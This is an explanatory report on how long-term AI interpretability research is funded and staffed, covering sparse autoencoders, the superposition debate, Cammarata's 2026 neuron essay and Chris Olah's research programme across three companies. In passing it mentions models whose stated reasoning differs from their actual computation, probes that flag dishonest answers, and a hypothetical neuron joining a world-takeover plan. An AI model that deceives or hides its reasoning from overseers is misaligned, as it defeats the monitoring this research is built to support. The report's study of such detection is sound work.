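# Funding and Institutions for Long-Term AI Interpretability Research

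## What is interpretability research, and who pays for it?

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks by examining the computation inside them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks, which are very large arrangements of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose a network's general layout, but the rules it follows come from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network's outputs are good enough. The engineers can read every parameter afterwards, but none is labelled with what it does.

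Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that AI models were inscrutable "black boxes". Anthropic now employs one of the larger teams in interpretability research. It says the team aims to explain what language models do and to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is doing. University groups, non-profits, government institutes and start-ups do similar work. Because the research is slow, it matters who funds it and for how long.

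### What a researcher does

A neuron in a neural network is a small calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. This rule is common, though many networks use slightly different ones. With inputs of 0.5 and 2 and weights of 3 and −0.5, the total is 1.5 − 1, so the neuron passes on 0.5. The numbers a network computes while processing an input are called its activations. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

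Suppose a researcher wants to know what one neuron in a small language model does. She runs a few million words of text through the model, records the neuron's activation at each word, and reads the passages where it was highest. They are all in French, so she hypothesizes that the neuron responds to French. Because it may also respond weakly to many other things, she looks at examples from several levels of activation, as Anthropic's researchers do. She then tests new sentences in French, Spanish and Italian to see whether the neuron activates as her hypothesis predicts.

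So far she has only a correlation. To find out whether the neuron matters, she switches it off by setting its activation to zero every time, leaves everything else alone, and measures how well the model predicts the next word. Researchers call this ablation. If the errors increase on French text but not on English, the neuron probably helps the model handle French. If switching off a randomly chosen neuron increases the errors just as much, she has learned very little. If the errors don't increase, the result is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may do the same job.

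In practice, a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. It might respond to French, chemical formulas and baseball scores, for example. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature is an internal pattern, usually involving many neurons, that researchers take to represent one concept.

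### Features, circuits and probes

To pull overlapping features apart, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, which is a second, auxiliary network that takes the activations of the first as its input. It recodes them as a long list of features, few of which are active at once, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an informal bulletin from its interpretability team, sets out the arithmetic:

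- features: f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)
- reconstruction: x̂ = W_d f + b_d
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖W_d,ᵢ‖

Here x is the list of activations, the W and b terms are the autoencoder's parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the average loss over a large set of examples. One term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the other grows with the number and strength of the active features. The researcher sets λ, the weight on the second term.

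A higher λ produces a shorter list of active features, which is easier for a person to read but leaves out more of what the model does. In one test on a one-layer model, with 131,072 features available, a low λ left about 100 features active at a time, and the reconstruction preserved 98% of the model's predictive performance on the team's measure. With a λ five times higher, about 20 features were active and the reconstruction preserved 91%.

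The procedure also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the features in its own computation. They might make sense to people but do nothing. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic checked this with a larger version of the switching-off test. He set features to zero, or doubled them, in a four-layer model, and compared the rise in prediction error with the rise caused by random disturbances with similar statistics. Changing the features raised the error more. The team called the results preliminary and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, so the results support the method but settle little about bigger models.

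A circuit is a set of connected components inside a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. The March issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) says that finding one can be labour-intensive, because the researcher has to specify a behaviour and then work out which components produce it. Samuel Marks and colleagues automated much of the search in a model of 70 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They estimated how much each feature contributed to a chosen output, kept those above a threshold, and tested the resulting circuit by removing it. According to Anthropic, removing a few components could eliminate the model's performance on the task.

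Probes are much cheaper. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. For example, a researcher might collect activations from a thousand honest answers and a thousand dishonest ones, train a probe to tell them apart, and use it to flag dishonest answers as the model produces them. If the probe works, the activations contain information about honesty, but the model may not rely on it. The probe may also miss kinds of dishonesty that were absent from the training examples.

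This research differs from most of what people called "explainable AI" in the 2010s. If a bank's model refused a loan, a typical method of that period would score how much each input, such as income or postcode, contributed to the refusal. LIME, a widely used example from 2016, calculates its scores by altering the input many times and recording how the output changes, without examining the network's internals. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the newer field that tries to reverse-engineer the specific mechanisms a network has learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. The distinction between the older and newer work is unclear in places, because some of the older scoring methods use a network's internals, and a probe on its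 own provides no evidence about mechanism.

Some interpretability researchers seek a near-complete account of how a network computes, an approach called ambitious interpretability. Others practice pragmatic interpretability, using whatever internal evidence helps with a chosen safety problem and judging the work by measurable results. The distinction matters to funders because they can see the results of pragmatic work much sooner.

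### The four sources of support

AI companies, philanthropies, public programmes and venture capital firms fund this work. There seems to be no survey of how long interpretability funding lasts, so the table gives the time horizons typical of each type of funding in general.

| Source | What it buys | Usual time horizon | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Salaries, large-scale computing, and access to models that outsiders cannot inspect | No fixed end date, but priorities can change within months | The company's leadership |
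| Philanthropy | Salaries at non-profits, university projects, fellowships for newcomers | One to three years for most grants, often less for individuals | The foundation's staff, and the donor behind it |
| Public programmes | University projects, doctoral students, shared computers, staff at government institutes | Three to five years for many research grants; yearly budgets for institutes | The agency at review, or the government and legislature that fund it |
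| Venture capital | A share in a company that hopes to sell interpretability tools or services | About 18 months to two years of spending per round; a return within the roughly ten-year life of a fund | Investors, by declining to join the next round |

A company researcher has no grant to renew and may work undisturbed for years, but the funding is not secure, because an executive can end the project with one decision. A university researcher with a four-year grant knows when the money will run out and, in most cases, can reasonably expect to receive it until then. However, the university researcher probably cannot study the largest models unless a developer has released an open-weight version, which outsiders can download and inspect.

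The funding sources also overlap. Anthropic pays its interpretability team, but outside investors finance Anthropic. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of who is working on what, names Amazon, Google and the venture capital firm Lightspeed among the company's backers. The table counts as venture capital only investment in firms whose product is interpretability itself. Investors in these firms have to care whether interpretability makes money, while investors in a chatbot company can be indifferent to whether its interpretability team does.

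### How many people do it

The best early figure comes from Anthropic's team, which guessed in April 2024 that there were "perhaps 50 full time positions" in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Seventeen of those positions were on the team itself, which had hired ten people during 2023. The team gave this estimate in a recruitment notice and did not publish a list of names or define who counted.

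Arb Research offers something broader and more recent, covering the year to 30 November 2025. It estimates full-time equivalents (two people on half time make one) for each research agenda, and for most agendas it also names funders. A selection:

| Agenda | Full-time equivalents | Funders named by Arb Research |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering (finding circuits and what they compute) | 100–200 | None |
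| Sparse coding (sparse autoencoders and relatives) | 50–100 | "everyone, roughly" |
| Monitoring concepts (probes and similar tools) | 50–100 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, academic groups |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, academic groups |
| Extracting latent knowledge (what a model represents but does not report) | 20–40 | Open Philanthropy, Anthropic, US National Science Foundation, academic grants |
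| Learning dynamics (how structure forms during training) | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
| Causal abstractions (matching a network to a simpler algorithm) | 10–30 | Academic groups, Google DeepMind, Goodfire |

Adding up the middle column would count some people more than once, because they appear under several agendas. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is listed under pragmatic interpretability, concept monitoring and at least three others. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" give the same range and the same ten names. One of the ten is Dario Amodei, who presumably spends much of his time on other work.

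There is also some reason to doubt each range on its own. Arb Research describes its team as non-specialists who spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Its description of its methods details how it gathered and sorted papers but gives no procedure for counting people. After publication, a reader from AE Studio, one of the organisations covered, pointed out that three titles listed as AE Studio's work did not exist, although the links led to real papers. However, the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best, and it is hard to find anyone else who has tried to cover the whole field in this much detail.

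Probably between one hundred and a few hundred people worked on interpretability full-time or the equivalent in 2025. Some of the apparent fourfold growth since April 2024 must come from the later count's wider definition, which includes academics and part-timers whom Anthropic may not have meant to count. Arb Research estimates that AI safety as a whole grows by around 20% a year, a rate at which 50 people in April 2024 would have become 67 by November 2025, though interpretability may well have grown faster.

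Company staffing is also hard to determine from outside. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) used a rough estimate to conclude that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large developers it compared, and interpretability accounts for only part of that share.

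### Why there is no reliable total

Spending is harder to estimate than headcount. Arb Research says it does not collate public funding figures, and the largest employers do not publish what they spend on interpretability. For Google DeepMind, Arb Research could find only one explicit figure, £1.3 billion for the whole organisation in 2024. An interpretability team would be a small part of that total, which Arb Research warns leaves out most of the real spending, including the computing for Google's Gemini models.

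Computing is also hard to price, because there may be no direct payment for it. The computing needed to train a sparse autoencoder rises with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and by April 2024 Anthropic was training them with millions of features. Finding text that activates each feature also takes a lot of computing. Anthropic's researchers search 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which with a million features makes 100 trillion combinations of token and feature. They soon had to split the work across many separate jobs. A company runs such jobs on machines it has already bought or rented for other purposes, while researchers elsewhere may use donated credits or a university cluster. An accountant could value this computing at market rates, at cost or at zero, and the resulting budgets would be very different.

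It is also hard to decide which salaries count as interpretability spending. In 2024, for example, Anthropic set up a working group to design models that would be easier to interpret, and made it part of both the interpretability team and the team that trains new models.

Many funders publish their grants, but the totals are hard to work out because funders and databases categorise grants differently. One database may file a project under interpretability and another under AI safety, machine learning or support for a named individual. A general grant to a non-profit may pay for interpretability along with other work. Money that one foundation gives to a smaller fund, which then gives it to a researcher, can be counted twice. Arb Research lists Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving as funders of different agendas, although they are the same organisation before and after a change of name.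 It lists no funder for reverse engineering, the largest interpretability agenda in its survey.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, estimates annual global investment in mechanistic interpretability at $10–100 million. The wide range reflects the uncertainty, and rough arithmetic can produce either end of it. Excluding computing, a hundred people at $100,000 each, a plausible cost for graduate students and junior researchers, come to $10 million. Two hundred people at $500,000 each, which is closer to what an AI company might pay, come to $100 million.

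## Why does interpretability take so long to yield results?

Since at least 2020, interpretability researchers have been trying to explain why a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. They settled on a leading explanation in 2022, built tools around it in 2023 and 2024, and found by 2025 that the tools did less than they had hoped. In October 2026 a researcher who had helped promote the explanation argued that he and others had misread much of the evidence for it, and the matter is still unresolved.

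### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The problem arose in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), mechanistic interpretability began as an attempt to reverse-engineer this model. Researchers studied its neurons individually and then traced the connections between them. The early results were encouraging because they showed how the model assembled circles from curves, and cars from wheels and windows.

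Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one, labelled 4e:55, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to tracing circuits. If one feeds into a later neuron, a researcher can't tell whether the later neuron is receiving information about cats or about cars. A circuit with ten such neurons, each with three possible meanings, has 59,049 possible combinations.

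Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation and demonstrated it in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network received a long list of numbers, one for the strength of each feature. It had to compress the list into a shorter one and then restore it:

- compressed list: h = Wx
- restored list: x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the original list, W and b are the network's parameters, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. In one experiment, the network had only 30 neurons to hold 400 features. The researchers varied how often each feature appeared. When features were common, the network kept the most important ones and discarded the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more of them, and they had to share neurons.

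A smaller example shows why rarity matters. Five features can share two neurons if their directions are spaced 72 degrees apart on a plane. Switching on one feature also produces a weak reading for its two neighbours, about 31% of the true reading (the cosine of 72 degrees). A suitable negative value of b pushes the weak readings to zero or below, and ReLU removes them, so the network can restore the list correctly. Errors occur mainly when two or more features are active together. This overlap occurs on about one input in a thousand if each feature is independently active 1% of the time, but on about four in five if each is active half the time. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so a language model could gain a lot of capacity this way with few errors.

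This hypothesis led researchers to look for overlapping patterns across many neurons. If it was right, examining neurons one by one was probably a mistake.

However, the toy networks showed only that superposition can happen. The researchers had chosen the features, so they knew what the network was compressing. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model. Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, gives three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without it. The simplest is a rotation. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, and represents one feature as (0.7, 0.7) and the other as (0.7, −0.7). Each neuron takes part in both features, although there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

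Four years later the question remains open for large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still classes superposition in language models as a hypothesis, and researchers are still looking for realistic tests. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes one that starts with a layer of 8,192 neurons, only a few of which can be active at once, in a model trained on ordinary text. The researchers then trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it, with an error of about 8% on their normalized measure. This let them study how mixed neurons emerge under compression by comparing the smaller layer with the original. The features came from real text this time, but the researchers still imposed the compression.

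### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders were the natural next step if superposition was the problem. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and that in 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues scaled the method to roughly 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

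The largest autoencoder listed 34 million features, but about two-thirds were "dead", meaning they never became active on the text the team used to check. Even so, the work was progress. In the 2023 work, the median score from a human rater indicated a confident, specific and consistent hypothesis about the feature. The blogger Zvi noted in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* that the 2024 team confirmed that neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet were harder to interpret than the features. The researchers could also use features to change the model's behaviour. When they turned up one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

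Problems with autoencoders appeared almost immediately. In June 2024 OpenAI released a tool for browsing the features of its autoencoders. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) tried it and found a feature that seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions and information passed to the Admiralty. A month later, a discussion in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's researchers publish, listed five hurdles that remained despite recent progress on superposition. One was that autoencoders were missing many features. Another was that features might be spread across several layers, while most autoencoders covered only one.

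Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the mood had changed by 2025. Different teams had produced conflicting maps of the same model. A feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no obvious connection to God. Tens of millions of dollars had gone into the field by then, according to the same account.

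The scores that researchers used to judge autoencoders were also flawed. Autoencoders can find apparently interpretable features even in networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Those features may simply reflect patterns in the input text. Some features from trained models clearly do come from learned computation, but the usual average scores often fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

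Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the most influential negative results in March 2025. The team compared two ways of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. One used ordinary probes, and the other used probes restricted to features from a sparse autoencoder. If those features were close to the concepts the model used, the autoencoder probes should have done better on unfamiliar prompts. The ordinary probes did better, and they needed much less compute. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team concluded that the field had probably over-invested in sparse autoencoders, and cut back its own fundamental work on them.

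It is debatable how much this should count against autoencoders. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers must already know what they are looking for. An autoencoder might reveal a problem nobody had thought to label, and some researchers think most of interpretability's value lies in finding such problems. DeepMind's team itself found autoencoders useful for spotting flaws in datasets. But by then several well-resourced teams had worked intensively on the method for about two years, and it is reasonable to expect a clear win over simple baselines in that time.

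### Cammarata's argument

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability start-up Goodfire, published an essay arguing that neurons were a good unit of study after all. He had co-written the 2020 paper that made neuron 4e:55 famous, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* notes. He looked at the neuron's images again, asked what single thing they might have in common, and answered that it was a V shape, which appears in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports his remark that this took about five seconds, after he had spent thousands of hours on the model.

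Interpreting the neuron as a V detector makes predictions that "cats and cars" does not. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to the Hindustan Times. Rounded shapes suppress it. This is decent evidence, although a V detector would also have to explain the cat legs on the original list. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as the underlying feature.

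He thinks most apparent mixtures have a similar explanation, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron learns one pattern and then extends to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to apparently meaningless characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and the Bengali fitted the pattern once he translated it. The newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates the idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated but are all produced in Italy.

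On this account superposition is one of several possible reasons why a neuron looks polysemantic, and a comparatively rare one. The others include poor tools, poor explanations and networks that learned badly. The essay offers three main figures:

| Model and year | Units examined | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's description of the neuron predicts its activations well enough | 1.7% |
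| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

The 2023 figure comes from an OpenAI project that Cammarata started. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of it, such as ["this neuron activates for military related words"]. A model then used only the description to guess the neuron's activation on each word of other passages, and the team measured how closely the guesses matched the real values. About 5,200 neurons scored above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. HeadTopics notes that this was the project's most generous measure.

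The 2026 standard is easier to meet, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if nobody can predict its activation accurately from a short description. The description may leave out offshoots and weak responses. GPT-2 XL has not changed since OpenAI released it in 2019, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, better explanations or a looser standard, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Sampling error matters little, since with 500 neurons the margin of error on 70% is about four percentage points either way.

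The 90% figure is for neuron poles rather than whole neurons, and it comes from a different model. The simplified neuron described earlier never has a negative activation, but many newer models, including Qwen3-32B, use neurons that can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron pole is one of these two ends. A neuron that is positive on legal French and negative on recipes could count as two clean units in an audit of poles, but it would count as one unit with two unrelated meanings in an audit of neurons. Even if 90% of poles are clean, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles, and some of those neurons would have two unrelated meanings.

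Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that around 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits preliminary, and the shares depend on where he sets the thresholds. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

### The replies

Some early reactions were extravagant, with one OpenAI employee suggesting that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Researchers in the field were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that researchers could know some of what a neuron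 does without knowing all of it, and that a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to something dangerous in combination with another. In his example, reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside one for socks.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on large sparse autoencoders, was also reportedly unexcited. Zvi quotes a social media post by Evžen Wybitul that lists Gao among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely "fine", but the post gives no specific objection. Zvi thinks the essay is important but oversold, and warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

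Nanda's point about definitions seems central. People are good at finding connections after the fact, and an AI system asked for a connection will nearly always supply one. Willison's odd feature could be a mixture, or it could be about answering to an authority, which would cover God, the doctor and the Admiralty. Methods designed to answer different questions also produce different results. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents break a neuron's behaviour into separate conditions and group those with similar meanings. With one of its steps left out, the system appears to have found an average of about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Cammarata might say that some of these groups derive from a single function.

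To test this fairly directly, one researcher could write down a neuron's single meaning, and another could use only that description to predict the neuron's response to new inputs, including inputs that should produce no response. Scoring the same 500 neurons by the 2023 rule would be even better, because it would show how much of the improvement remains when the standard stays the same.

Cammarata has some independent support. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, and they used this to trace circuits through neurons directly. If the result holds widely, researchers may often be able to do without the auxiliary network. But the result concerns how many neurons a circuit needs, and some of those neurons could still have several meanings.

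### Four causes of delay

*Toy Models of Superposition* appeared in September 2022. A three-year grant that began then would have ended six months after DeepMind's negative results and a year before Cammarata's essay. The grantee could have done excellent work throughout and still finished without knowing whether the central hypothesis was true. Four features of the work help explain why.

The most basic reason is that there is no ground truth. A programmer can check an account of how a program works against its source code, but researchers have no such reference for a neuron in a language model. They have to rely on indirect tests, such as whether a description predicts activations. They can also switch parts of the model off. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Anthropic's Emmanuel Ameisen compares this to studying a mouse. An explanation can pass these tests and still be incomplete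 or misleading. The cats-and-cars reading of 4e:55 survived for years partly because it was accurate, though incomplete.

Interpretability is also slow because people do much of the analysis by hand. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method that replaces parts of a model with more interpretable features and then maps how those features lead from a prompt to an answer. The maps are large, and people have to group and interpret the features in them. According to Anthropic, this took a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words, and the team got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. If "a few" means three, and failures take as long as successes, each satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours. A hundred of them would take one person more than seven months.

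Labelling every neuron by hand would take much longer. Assume that a careful person needs ten minutes to read a neuron's examples, form a hypothesis and try a few new inputs. For GPT-2 XL the arithmetic is:

- 307,200 neurons × 10 minutes = 3,072,000 minutes
- 3,072,000 ÷ 60 = 51,200 hours
- 51,200 ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = 25.6, or about 26 person-years

GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and labeling them at the same rate would take 137 person-years, or twice that if each pole needed its own ten minutes. Ten minutes is an assumption, and the total rises or falls in proportion to it. The work would produce only a list of labels, and a researcher would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

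The third cause is the need for large amounts of computing and storage. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two main models the team covered. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations. Storing that much data commercially would cost about $450,000 a month, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte per month.

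DeepMind paid this cost once, and anyone can now download the results. Researchers who want to try a different method have to find their own computing power, and they usually work on a smaller scale. For example, *DUNE* (2026) introduces a way to divide a polysemantic neuron into parts that add up to the original. Its language model experiments use two models, with 270 million and 600 million parameters, and limit each to about two billion tokens of text to keep the cost manageable. These compromises are sensible, but they leave it uncertain whether the method works on models that people use for serious tasks.

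Finally, each new model has different parameters, so a map of the old one no longer applies. Neuronpedia, an open platform for interpretability tools, lists separate sets of autoencoders for Gemma 2, 3 and 4, and for Qwen 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Templeton's team published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and Anthropic released that model's successor the following month. A change of design can be worse. One method from 2023 produced diagrams of the text that activates each neuron, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it worked only on an uncommon type of model and that its accuracy fell in the later layers.

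Researchers can avoid this by studying an old model that will never change, which is one attraction of GPT-2, but the findings may be of limited use. If Cammarata is right that bigger models learn narrower and more recognizable neurons, GPT-2 XL gives too pessimistic a picture of current models. It could equally give too optimistic a picture, because a model that can barely hold a conversation is unlikely to contain the mechanisms needed for sophisticated deception.

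### How much AI assistance helps

Hand labour is the cause of delay that AI assistance has reduced most. The estimate of 26 person-years for labelling is no longer realistic, because AI systems now do most of the work. OpenAI's 2023 study was an early demonstration, on a model that Willison called "much older" in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

The cost of describing neurons fell quickly. In October 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Describing all of the roughly 459,000 neurons by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person 38 years. The descriptions were cheap to produce because they came from a model with only 8 billion parameters, and on automated measures they were about as good as a human expert's. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual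 Stream* announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community. Labelling that many neurons by hand would take more than 700 person-years.

A researcher with a full set of AI-written labels can check a sample instead of labeling every neuron herself. Checking 500 neurons at ten minutes each takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks. A sample of that size is enough to estimate how good the labels are on average, but it is a poor way to find rare exceptions. If one neuron in 10,000 had a dangerous role that its label omitted, GPT-2 XL would contain about 31 such neurons, and a random sample of 500 would have only a 5% chance of including at least one.

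Nanda's worry about combinations is harder to address. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and checking each for one second would take a single machine roughly 1,500 years. Researchers could split the work across many machines and skip most pairs, since nearly all are probably irrelevant, but they would need a good method for choosing which to check. Larger groups of neurons have far more possible combinations. Cammarata is more hopeful, because he expects each explanation to constrain the ones around it, as in a crossword. This is plausible, but unlike crossword solvers, researchers have no answer key to check their explanations against.

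AI assistance may also make the lack of ground truth worse. When one AI system writes the explanations and another marks them, they may share the same blind spots, and a fluent explanation is easy to accept. Researchers can reduce this risk with tests that need no written explanation, since a persuasive one then can't inflate the score. *DUNE* used a test in which a language model had to pick the odd one out of five passages, four of which activate the same neuron. It also used a second measure that involved no language-model judge. Both tests show whether a neuron's examples belong together, but neither shows what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

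Computing costs could rise or fall. Running AI agents over millions of neurons takes a lot of computing, which offsets some of the savings on salaries. But Cammarata's approach doesn't require a second network for each model, so if neurons turn out to be good enough units of analysis, researchers could avoid much of the expense of a project like Gemma Scope.

Faster labelling also helps with changing models, because a team might finish a map while the model is still in use, but it doesn't make the map last. Goodfire had an automated system for labelling features when it built the tools in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, and it had deprecated those tools by February 2026. Researchers can now label each new model's features much faster, but they still disagree about what should count as a single meaning.

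## How has one research programme lasted across three companies?

Chris Olah has studied what happens inside neural networks since about 2013, first at Google, then at OpenAI and, since 2021, at Anthropic, which he co-founded. This programme produced the work on circuits, superposition and the large autoencoders trained on Claude, so it has outlasted several of its own methods. Apart from a fellowship at the start, his employers paid for nearly all of it.

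### Google Brain

The fellowship came from the foundation of the investor Peter Thiel, which gives young people $100,000 to spend two years on something other than a degree. Olah won one in 2012, after dropping out of the University of Toronto. He worked on 3D printers for about a year, then switched to machine learning with help from Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks and treated him much like a graduate student. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Olah said the endorsement mattered more to him than the money because the adults in his life stopped objecting.

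Olah then gave a talk at Google, and Jeff Dean, one of its most senior engineers, offered him an internship at Google Brain, a research group of about 30 people. The internship lasted two years and led to a permanent job. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *Who is Chris Olah?* that he spent a total of three years at Google Brain, starting in 2015, but Olah remembers five or six.

Google Brain had no interpretability team for Olah to join. He did some work on other projects, including Google's machine learning software, but spent most of his time trying to see what networks were doing. He recalls very few others with the same interest. They included Matthew Zeiler, who did a little work on it and more or less stopped, and Alex Mordvintsev, who made the discovery behind DeepDream in 2015. DeepDream repeatedly adjusts a picture so that chosen neurons activate more strongly, producing hallucinatory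 images full of dogs and slugs. The images were hugely popular for a month or two, and Olah received a lot of email from psychologists. The attention did little to advance the research, partly because he and his colleagues didn't yet understand what they had found. They later developed the technique into feature visualization, which shows much more clearly what a neuron responds to.

We can only infer why Google paid for this work. Most researchers at the time were trying to make AI more capable, and Google had no obvious use for explanations of how its networks worked. But Olah was very good at illustrating machine learning, and his salary was a tiny expense. Google was probably paying for a promising young researcher and didn't much mind what he studied. By his own account, many of the things he tried early on didn't work very well, so a funder who wanted results within a year might have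 given up on him.

The programme moved between companies, but nobody seems to have cancelled it. After a few years Olah had a definite and, in his words, "very idiosyncratic" idea of how to do interpretability research, and wanted to build a group around it. He also wanted to practise open-notebook science, in which researchers publish their work as they do it. He discussed this with Dean and his manager, who were supportive, and they all agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it.

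### OpenAI's Clarity team

Olah moved to OpenAI in 2018 and founded its interpretability team, called Clarity. Neither he nor OpenAI seems to have published the team's size. OpenAI's reasons for hiring him are unclear, although Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that his work at Google had attracted its attention. He also had a growing reputation among people worried about advanced AI, which gave an organisation that wanted to be known for safety good reason to employ him. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, an essay from his time at OpenAI, describes how its writer gained a "Chris Olah hat", meaning a habit of asking how an idea would look to Olah.

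The team pursued what it called the circuits agenda, an attempt to understand neural networks fully. Its best-known work was on the image model InceptionV1. It also studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and found neurons that responded to a concept in several forms. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name.

These results covered very little of what networks do. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), another interview with Wiblin, Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. He called this gap the main downside of the approach, but thought there were several ways around it. OpenAI had therefore funded more than two years of work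 whose value depended on scaling the approach up enormously, which nobody had yet done.

In December 2020, Olah left OpenAI with a group of colleagues to start Anthropic. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counts at least eleven people, while Quiroz-Gutierrez counts an original seven, possibly because the larger count includes early staff who were not founders. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the departures to concerns about AI safety.

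Olah gave Wiblin a more specific argument for the new company. He thought large models differed in kind from small ones, so researchers had to study the largest to learn what mattered. Researchers who waited for others to train these models would be one to three years behind, with university groups the furthest behind. Even a safety team inside a company that trained large models might be six months to a year behind if it didn't work closely with the people training them, because it would lack their expertise and have to build its own tools. At Anthropic, he wanted one tightly knit team to both train large models and do safety research.

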